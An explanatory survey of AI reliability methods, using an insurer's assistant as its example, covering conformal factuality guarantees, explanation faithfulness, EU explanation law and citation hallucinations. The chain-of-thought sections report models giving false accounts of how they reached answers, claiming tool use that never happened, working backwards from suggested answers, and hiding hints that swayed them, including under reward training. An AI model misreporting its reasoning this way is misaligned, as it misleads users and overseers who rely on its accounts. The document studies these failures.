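The insurer's assistant is right about 85% of the time, so 99 marked answers might include 84 right and 15 wrong ones. The 90th smallest safe threshold is then the sixth-lowest score among the wrong answers. This score is 0.46 for the calibrated scorer A. The assistant declines to answer the lowest-scoring group, and 80 of the 980 questions (8%) get a wrong answer. The overconfident scorer C has a threshold of 0.90 and leads to the same decisions. Scorer B gives every answer 0.847, so its threshold is also 0.847, and the assistant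 meets its limit by never answering.

This limit applies to all questions, including those that the assistant declines. If it declined half of them and 10% of all questions got a wrong answer, one in five of the answers given would be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore offers two guarantees, one on how often the model answers and one on how often those answers are right. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right, the best result among the methods compared.

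A system can also return several candidate answers instead of declining. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims to guarantee that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer. "The deductible is $250 or $500" might help a claims specialist who can check which amount is correct, but it is less useful to a customer.

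### Cutting false claims from long answers

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a method they call conformal factuality, which deletes doubtful claims from an answer instead of withholding the whole answer. If one of ten claims in a letter is doubtful, the system can still send the other nine. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The system deletes the claims that score too low, and a language model merges the rest into a new text.

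Take a letter about a burst pipe:

| Claim | Score | Right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy covers burst pipes | 0.96 | Yes |
| The deductible is $500 | 0.91 | Yes |
| The customer has 60 days to report the damage | 0.82 | No |
| The insurer needs a plumber's invoice | 0.74 | Yes |
| The policy covers hotel costs | 0.55 | No |

The safe threshold is now the lowest one at which every remaining claim is correct. Here it is 0.82, the highest score of any false claim. Using this threshold also removes the correct claim about the invoice. For a letter with no false claims, the safe threshold is 0.

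The developers find the safe threshold for each of 99 marked letters and take the 90th smallest, say 0.88. By the same argument about ranks, a new letter cut at 0.88 has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, provided the merging step neither adds nor drops claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, marking its answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets by hand. They scored each claim by how many of five further answers repeated it. For short biographies, removing low-scoring claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, with a quarter of the claims removed. On mathematics problems, it rose by a similar amount, with only about 10% of the claims removed.

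The 90% is also an average over possible sets of marked examples, and a company has only one such set. With 99 examples and no ties, the true figure for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. With 999 examples, it differs by about 1 point.

A letter with one false claim among twenty counts as a failure, just like one that is entirely false. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with image descriptions, instead limits the average share of remaining claims that are false. This is more lenient, because a 10% limit would allow every ten-claim description to contain one error.

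### The guarantee is an average

Suppose 900 of the insurer's questions are easy and 100 are hard. If 97% of the easy letters and 27% of the hard ones contain no false claims, then 873 + 27 = 900 of the 1,000 letters contain none. This meets the 90% guarantee, but a customer with a hard question will probably receive a letter with a false claim.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues had open models write about eight kinds of subject. They set a single threshold for all eight, with a target of 80% of answers containing no false claim. For Gemma-3-12B, the actual share ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films.

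Without strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual question unless it returns practically nothing. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) explain this in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* and instead aim for guarantees within listed groups, such as medical fields. If the groups don't overlap, developers can handle each one separately, as with calibration, but at a 90% target the method would then remove all the text from answers in a group with only eight marked answers.

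Rubashevskii and colleagues avoid listing groups. A small neural network learns to predict from the prompt how strict a threshold the answer will need. The method rescales the scores by this prediction before it sets a single threshold. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-12B:

| Subject | Single threshold: no false claim | Claims removed | Adaptive: no false claim | Claims removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
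| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 79% | 78% | 81% |
| Inventions | 86% | 88% | 80% | 83% |
| Films | 88% | 85% | 80% | 81% |

The adaptive method mostly moves deletions from easy subjects to hard ones. Its formal guarantee still holds only on average over all prompts, so the consistent results across subjects are an experimental finding that might not carry over to an insurer's topics.

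Both methods also deleted about 81% of Gemma's correct claims and left fewer than five claims per answer on average, even though the target allowed one answer in five to contain an error.

### Weak scores and short answers

The method deletes so many claims because the threshold depends on the false claims with the highest scores. If ten of the 99 marked letters each contain a false claim that scores 0.99, the threshold can't be lower than 0.99, and the method deletes almost all the other claims too. The main way to reduce these deletions is to improve the scores.

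Noh, Lee and colleagues improve both the scores and how they are combined in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026). Their method, MACI, scores each claim with a weighted average of ratings from three language models. It then keeps claims, from the highest score to the lowest, while the product of their scores stays above a threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so MACI keeps three claims at a threshold of 0.90. If errors are independent, the product estimates the probability that all the kept claims are right. The guarantee doesn't depend on independence, because MACI sets the threshold from marked answers, separately for each group.

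The table shows the share of claims that survived on a set of medical questions. All three methods met their targets overall.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single threshold, as in Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| MACI | 71% | 50% | 30% |

MACI clearly keeps the most claims, but Noh and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. On a filtered version of the same benchmark, Cherian and colleagues had reported keeping 39% of claims at the 90% target with their own improved scores, and 24% with scores based on how often sampled answers repeat a claim. Retention also varies by subject, and on biographies MACI kept only 25% of claims at the 90% target.

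Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Cherian and colleagues also let the stated probability vary between answers so that at least 70% of the claims are usually kept. In their example about a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removes nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee keeps almost all of it. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed results well. In effect, the reader gets a calibrated confidence score for the whole text. Noh and colleagues object that high-stakes uses need a fixed, low error rate, and an insurer, for example, is unlikely to send a letter that it considers only 63% likely to be free of errors.

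A system can also meet a high guarantee with useless output. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that an answer with no claims left counts as free of false claims. They recommend reporting how many answers still contain claims and whether those claims are enough to answer the question. In their tests of systems that work from reference documents, high targets left many answers empty. Small classifiers that check whether the document supports a claim did at least as well as language models used as scorers, with less than a hundredth of the computation. For an insurer that already has the policy document, such a classifier looks like the best place to start.

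Deletion can't add what the model left out, and it can remove a correct detail that the customer needs, such as the reporting deadline.

### Reasoning with several steps

In a calculation, later steps depend on earlier ones. If the system deletes the step that subtracts the deductible but keeps the final payout, the payout may be right, but the reader can't see how it was calculated. Mohri and Hashimoto's method counts a text as correct if each claim is correct on its own, according to the formal account in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025). The steps that remain may therefore all be correct without forming a coherent argument.

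*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) represents an argument as a graph whose nodes are steps. The system only adds to the graph as it builds the argument, so a false step stays in once it is added. Calibration therefore needs only the earliest version of each marked argument that contains a false step. The system stops building when the score crosses the resulting threshold, and the finished argument contains no false step with the chosen probability. A better scorer lets the system build longer arguments but doesn't change the guarantee.

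An agent that settles insurance claims raises a similar difficulty. Each action affects what the agent sees next, so the steps within a task are not exchangeable. The insurer can instead treat each whole task as one example, grade 99 finished tasks, and have the agent hand a task over to a person when its score is too low. The guarantee then covers the outcome of new tasks, but not the individual steps.

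### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails when new questions differ systematically from the marked ones. Noh and colleagues created such a difference by putting easier medical questions in the marked set and harder ones in the test set. The target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claim, but only 65% to 77% did, depending on the group.

A partial repair is to give more weight to the marked examples that resemble the new questions. Suppose holidaymakers raise the share of travel questions from 40% to 80%. Each marked travel answer then gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each marked answer about home insurance gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The threshold moves so that the answers with safe thresholds at or below it carry about 90% of the total weight.

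Real shifts rarely come with such clear labels. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. The more an old prompt looks like a new one, the more weight its marked answer gets. This requires a batch of new prompts, but not marked answers to them. On multiple-choice questions, Lin and colleagues report error rates closer to the target than with the standard method.

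A similar correction brought Noh and colleagues' results back to between 75% and 84%. At a target of 90%, it raised them from 82–88% to 89–94%, but the share of claims kept in the middle group fell from 55% to 27%. Weighting also assumes that the right answer to a given question stays the same, so if the insurer changes its travel policy, it needs newly marked answers.

Changing the model can also break the guarantee. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold on GPT-4's answers and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the results fell below the target in some cases, most clearly in mathematics. The share of answers without a false claim also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the marked examples brought the share back to the target, but left far more answers empty.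 An insurer should therefore mark a new set of answers whenever it changes its model, prompt or search system.

### Errors in the marks

The guarantee refers to whatever the grader counts as right. If the grader misses false claims, the safe thresholds will be too low. Suppose 90% of the shortened letters pass the grader, but 5% of all the shortened letters pass only because the grader overlooked an error. The share without a false claim could then be as low as 85%.

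The opposite error, rejecting true claims, makes the system delete too much. If a grader rejects 5% of true claims, independently of each other, a letter with twenty true claims has a 64% chance of at least one such rejection (1 − 0.95²⁰). That letter's safe threshold must then be at least the score of the rejected claim, which may be very high. Even a fairly accurate grader can therefore raise the final threshold a great deal.

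Mohri and Hashimoto marked their answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier marks. Marking by hand is slow, so later studies mostly use language models instead. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared its marks with people's on 40 claims. The marks mostly agreed, and where they differed, GPT-4o had usually rejected a correct claim, which is the safer error. But 40 claims are too few to establish how often it accepts a false one.

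Graders also apply different standards. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct, while *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) accepts only claims its grader labels as supported and counts irrelevant or unverifiable ones as failures.

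## Explanations of how an answer was produced

A confidence score doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer. Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant, "Why is my deductible $500?" The customer may want to know what caused the assistant to give that figure, or may want a reason to believe it. A policy schedule that lists $500 is a good reason to believe the figure, even if the assistant guessed it without using the schedule. To explain what caused the answer, an explanation has to describe what happened inside the system.

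### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. For example, a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may act on reasons that had no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

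People can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need one. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that mattered to the model, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and make better decisions, but the highlights are in effect a confidence score and have nothing to do with how the model works.

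Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can nearly always find an input for which the explanation is inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is on different tasks and inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

### Scores for input features

Feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or a customer's age, a score for its influence on the output. Two influential early methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017.

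LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these outputs, giving more influence to copies close to the original. The weights in the sum are the scores, which describe the model only near that one input and depend on how LIME altered it.

SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each feature produces. Suppose the insurer has a separate model that scores claims for the risk of fraud, and it holds back any payment with a score of 50 or more:

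| Claim in the first month of the policy | Invoice missing | Fraud score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 |

For a claim with both features, the early date adds 10 points if it is counted first (from 10 to 20) and 50 if it is counted second (from 30 to 80). Its Shapley value is the average, 30. The missing invoice adds 20 points if it is counted first and 60 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is 40. The two values add up to 70, the difference between this claim's score (80) and the score of a claim with neither feature (10).

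These numbers are correct but can easily mislead. The table shows that a later claim would have scored 30, but a customer who subtracts 30 from 80 would conclude that it would have scored 50 and that the insurer would still have held the payment. Most of the 70 points come from the combination of the two features, and the Shapley values split that effect between them.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that methods which highlight parts of the input assume that each part contributes independently. Researchers can check the highlights by erasure, which means deleting parts of the input. If the highlights are accurate, deleting the parts with the highest scores should change the output, and deleting those with the lowest scores shouldn't. Erasure can fail too. If a letter mentions a burst pipe twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, even though the model relied on the burst pipe.

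For a language model, feature scores can show which words in the prompt affected the answer. If the "$500" in the policy schedule has a high score, the assistant probably used the schedule. The score doesn't show how the model used the figure, or whether the schedule is up to date.

### Tracing the computation inside a model

Other methods trace the steps between input and output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A model's individual neurons usually serve several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million units that often each represent a single recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which units influenced which others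 and removed the weak connections.

The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas units in the original model and activated units for California instead. The model then wrote "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

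The intervention makes this better evidence than any text the model could write about itself. However, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the method captures a small part of what the model computes. It also can't explain why the model attends to one part of the prompt instead of another, and someone has to label the units by hand. Like a probe, the method needs access to the model's activations.

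### Explanations written after the answer

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one after it answers. The model generates the explanation from the conversation so far, as it does any other text. The explanation can't have caused the answer, because the answer came first. It could still accurately report how the answer was produced, but nothing in the process ensures that. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that training a system on explanations written by people makes its explanations plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

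Lindsey and colleagues compared one such explanation with a trace of the model's computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used something like a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody wrote down.

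The school method does give 95, so the explanation justifies the answer, and a reader who checked every step would find no mistake. But it is a false account of how the answer was produced.

### The chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads it while writing the answer. It can therefore be part of the cause. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for counting it as a faithful explanation:

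- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning covers up.
- The text includes all the critical causes, though not every internal computation.
- The steps are sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

Soundness is an odd requirement because an accurate record of bad reasoning is still accurate. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly necessary, although they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

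Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or replaced the whole chain with a row of full stops. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the original text. The full stops didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a chain of thought doesn't come merely from the extra computation. Reasoning was often more faithful in smaller models than in larger ones, and it was less faithful on easier addition problems.

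The results fit the idea, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) takes from several later studies, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Otherwise, the model may settle on an answer early and then write steps that don't affect it. Looking up a deductible is easy, so the assistant's reasoning about it may well have no effect on the answer. Working out a payout from three clauses and a payment history is harder, so the reasoning there probably does affect the answer.

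Lindsey and colleagues also traced three of Claude 3.5 Haiku's chains of thought. When the prompt asked for the square root of 0.64, the model actually computed the square root of 64. When the prompt asked for the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly, its chain of thought included a claim to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of any real calculation. In the third case, the prompt included a person's final answer of 4 to the whole problem. The step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the chain of thought ended at those instead. Suggesting an answer had no effect on the square root.

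### The hint test

Tracing a chain of thought takes expert work and access to the model's internals. A cheaper test needs only text:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the question only if the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

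The rate is the share of answers changed to the hinted option for which the chain of thought mentions the hint. If 200 of 1,000 answers change this way and 50 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the rate is 25%.

Researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still omit something that influenced the answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the rates only modestly. When training led a model to exploit hints more often for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

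Young gave a similar test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and information in the metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. User opinions were among the least mentioned hints, at 53.9%. This kind of hint matters most to an insurer, because customers often write things like "I think my deductible is $250, right?"

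By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers omit most of the reasoning, including any mention of the hint. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

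Small differences between such rates mean little. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and the 89.9% for its successor come from different studies with different classifiers, so comparing them doesn't show how much DeepSeek's models improved.

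### What a missing hint proves

A chain of thought that never mentions the hint may still describe real reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A hint that favours answer C may lead the model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments may then lead it to choose C. An explanation that gives only the arguments omits the hint but accurately reports the later steps.

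The researchers first ran the hint test on three small open models. As usual, at least 80% of the chains of thought left out the hint. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many set-ups, and 60% in one, so some of the chains that left out the hint had still affected the answers. Many other answers stayed the same without the reasoning.

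Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and measured how often at least one in a group of k mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion and k was 16, the figure was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b and below 50% for two Llama models. For hints in the metadata or in visual marks, more samples hardly raised the figure. They take the rise with k as a sign that the shorter accounts were merely incomplete. That seems too generous, because if each response independently has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is still 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and a user normally reads only one explanation.

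Their best evidence comes from measuring how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the chain of thought. Part of the effect passed through it even when the text didn't mention the hint, so the text did influence the answer.

Barez and colleagues accept that the hint test can overstate the problem but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. How dangerous it is depends on what the chain of thought is used for. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes from its experiments that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that models use for tasks that need memory or planning. A scratchpad that is often incomplete can still help a developer look for signs of a plan to cheat, but a customer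 who wants to know why the insurer refused a particular claim needs the actual cause.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, an insurer could ask an assistant whether a pipe burst before the policy began and, in a separate conversation, whether it burst after. If the assistant says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong, however convincing the reasons are. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

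### From a true account to a good answer

An explanation can be faithful when the answer is wrong, and unfaithful when it is right:

| | Faithful account | Unfaithful account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | The assistant copies $500 from the current schedule and says so | The model adds 36 and 59 by its own method and describes the school method |
| Wrong answer | The assistant copies $250 from last year's schedule and says so | The assistant adopts a customer's wrong guess and cites an unrelated clause |

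An explanation therefore doesn't make an answer good. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer is still valuable, because the claims specialist can see the date on the schedule and repair the search. An unfaithful one could lead the specialist to look for the error in the wrong place, and the insurer might then rewrite a clause that had nothing to do with it.

An answer can be right even when the written reasoning contains a visible mistake. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may wrongly calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, to compute the perimeter without mentioning the correction. The final answer is right, but a reader following the written steps would not reach it. A specialist who rejected every answer with a faulty step would reject some correct ones.

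Many researchers nonetheless treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model works. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on the subject from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify extracts from them. In 217, a central claim depended on the chain of thought being faithful. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35. These counts are estimates because they rely on GPT-4o's classifications.

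### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In a case that reached the EU's highest court, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing too low. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

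In February 2025, the court ruled on what this means. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment*, states that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. The person must also be able to challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law can't rule out access whenever trade secrets are involved.

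In the terms used here, the ruling calls for an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible. A convincing text written by a language model after the decision would probably not satisfy the ruling unless the company could show that the text was true. The court suggests that it may be appropriate to state how different personal data would have changed the result. For the held insurance payment, the insurer could write that with an invoice the score would have been 20 instead of 80, and that it would have paid. Anyone with access to the model can check this statement by running the model again, and the statement avoids the misunderstanding that Shapley values can cause. But it doesn't show whether a missing invoice is a fair reason to suspect fraud.

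Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that those affected consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies to decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with one exception. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) mentions credit scoring and recruitment among the uses on that list. In insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so the right wouldn't extend to a home insurer's chat assistant.

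The organisation that uses an AI system is responsible for explaining the system's decisions, even if another company built it. If the organisation buys the system, it therefore needs a contract that entitles it to enough information to explain individual decisions.

When the right takes practical effect is less clear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But in July the EU published an amendment that postponed the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself was not postponed, so it may already apply formally, but it depends on the postponed classification, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. The GDPR right is already in force.

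## Citations and other reasons a reader can check

A justification is a set of reasons or sources that support an answer, whether or not the system used them to produce it. For example, a customer who asks why the deductible is $500 may only want evidence for the figure, such as the policy schedule.

A justification can be useful without being faithful, that is, without describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model outputs the statement that 8,633 isn't prime because it equals 89 × 97. This proof is valid whether the model found the factors by exhaustive search or by chance, and anyone with a calculator can check it in seconds.

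Most reasons are weaker than a proof, so it matters how the model chose them. Suppose nine documents list the deductible as $500 and an old one lists it as $250. An assistant that settles on $250 before looking for support can cite the old one. The customer sees a real document that agrees with the answer and has no way of knowing about the other nine.

### Four properties of a citation

A reader who trusts a citation assumes that the source exists, that it supports the sentence, that the model drew on it and that its content is true. Each assumption can fail:

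| Property | Example of a failure | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source exists | The assistant cites a guide to water damage that nobody ever published | Look for the source |
| It supports the sentence | The assistant gives customers 60 days to report damage and cites the current policy, which gives them 30 | Read the source |
| The model drew on it | The assistant guesses $500, and another program then attaches the schedule, which happens to agree | Change the figure in the schedule and ask again |
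| Its content is true | The assistant copies $250 from a schedule with a misprint | Compare the source with other evidence |

The last three examples each fail in only one way. An invented source also fails the second and third tests, because it can't support a sentence or influence the model, though the sentence may still be true.

In Mata v. Avianca, the best-known case of invented sources, a court in 2023 fined lawyers $5,000 who had cited at least six decisions that don't exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers responded to the court's questions by submitting copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. A reader who doubts a citation should therefore look for the source outside the system that supplied it.

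False content in a real source is harder to catch, because following the link seems to confirm the answer. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, described a September 2025 Google update that never happened. Perplexity cited two real blog posts about the update, both AI-generated. In another case, the BBC's Thomas Germain wrote on his own website that he was the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs, and made up a championship as evidence. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim.

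### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

If an answer makes ten claims and has eight citations, six of which support their claims, its citation precision is 6/8, or 75%. If each of the six fully supports a different claim, recall is 6/10, or 60%. If two of them support the same claim, only five claims have support and recall is 50%.

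Precision estimates how often a link will support the claim it is attached to, and recall shows how much of the answer a reader could confirm by following the links. A developer who reports only one of them can easily mislead readers, since an answer with ten claims and a single good citation has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%. Neither measure tests whether the sources are right, so an answer that accurately repeats a false source, such as the one about Germain's championship, could score 100% on both.

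In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang measured an average citation precision of 74.5% and an average citation recall of 51.5% across four early AI search engines. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others, which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools that retrieve documents.

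More recent systems rarely invent a source when they can search the web, but they often misreport what it contains. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives these error rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on the research questions:

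| | Without web search | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source doesn't exist | 38.6% | 7% |
| The source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Web search returns real documents, so the model is less likely to make one up, but it may still summarise them incorrectly. If both rows refer to the same claims, at least 22% of the claims made with web search had a real source that didn't support them. Across all four fields, Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated in about 30% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

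Accuracy figures for search assistants tend to look more reassuring than citation figures, but an answer can be right even if the page it links to doesn't mention the subject. An analysis for the New York Times, cited by Search Engine Journal, found that Google's AI Overviews answered 85% of 4,326 SimpleQA questions correctly with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3.

### Whether the newest models still invent references

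In November 2026, news outlets reported that new AI models had nearly stopped inventing references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays an article in *Nature*, reports that they do so "almost never, or never at all".

The source of the reports is *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a blog post by Queen and Zou (2026) that has not yet been peer-reviewed. The two Stanford researchers retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invent citations, "though some models still do". UA.News omits that qualification.

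Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. If the effect here is the share of fake citations, the finding could expire with 11% of citations still fake, and individual models could be worse. The best models seem to be well below that, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes them as "at or approaching zero". The findings on invented software package names and on hallucinations in niche fields have weakened but haven't expired.

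The citation test also covers only whether the source exists. A literature review could pass it and still misreport every work on its list.

### Why courts and journals still find them

Charlotin's database lists court decisions that found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

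These figures don't contradict the Stanford result, partly because a running total keeps growing even when new cases become rarer. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Better models may be one cause, but lawyers may also have become more careful.

Many of the errors also involve real sources. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real ones and 20% were false quotations.

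People don't always use the newest models either. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report on a senior British prosecutor who relied on a precedent that doesn't exist. The Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer in an internet search. Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. In October 2026, an appeals court moved the case to another judge.

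The number of invented references can also rise even as models improve, if people request many more references. For example, suppose people ask for 1,000 references from a model that invents 55% of them, and a few years later ask for 100,000 from models that invent 1%. The number of invented references rises from 550 to 1,000.

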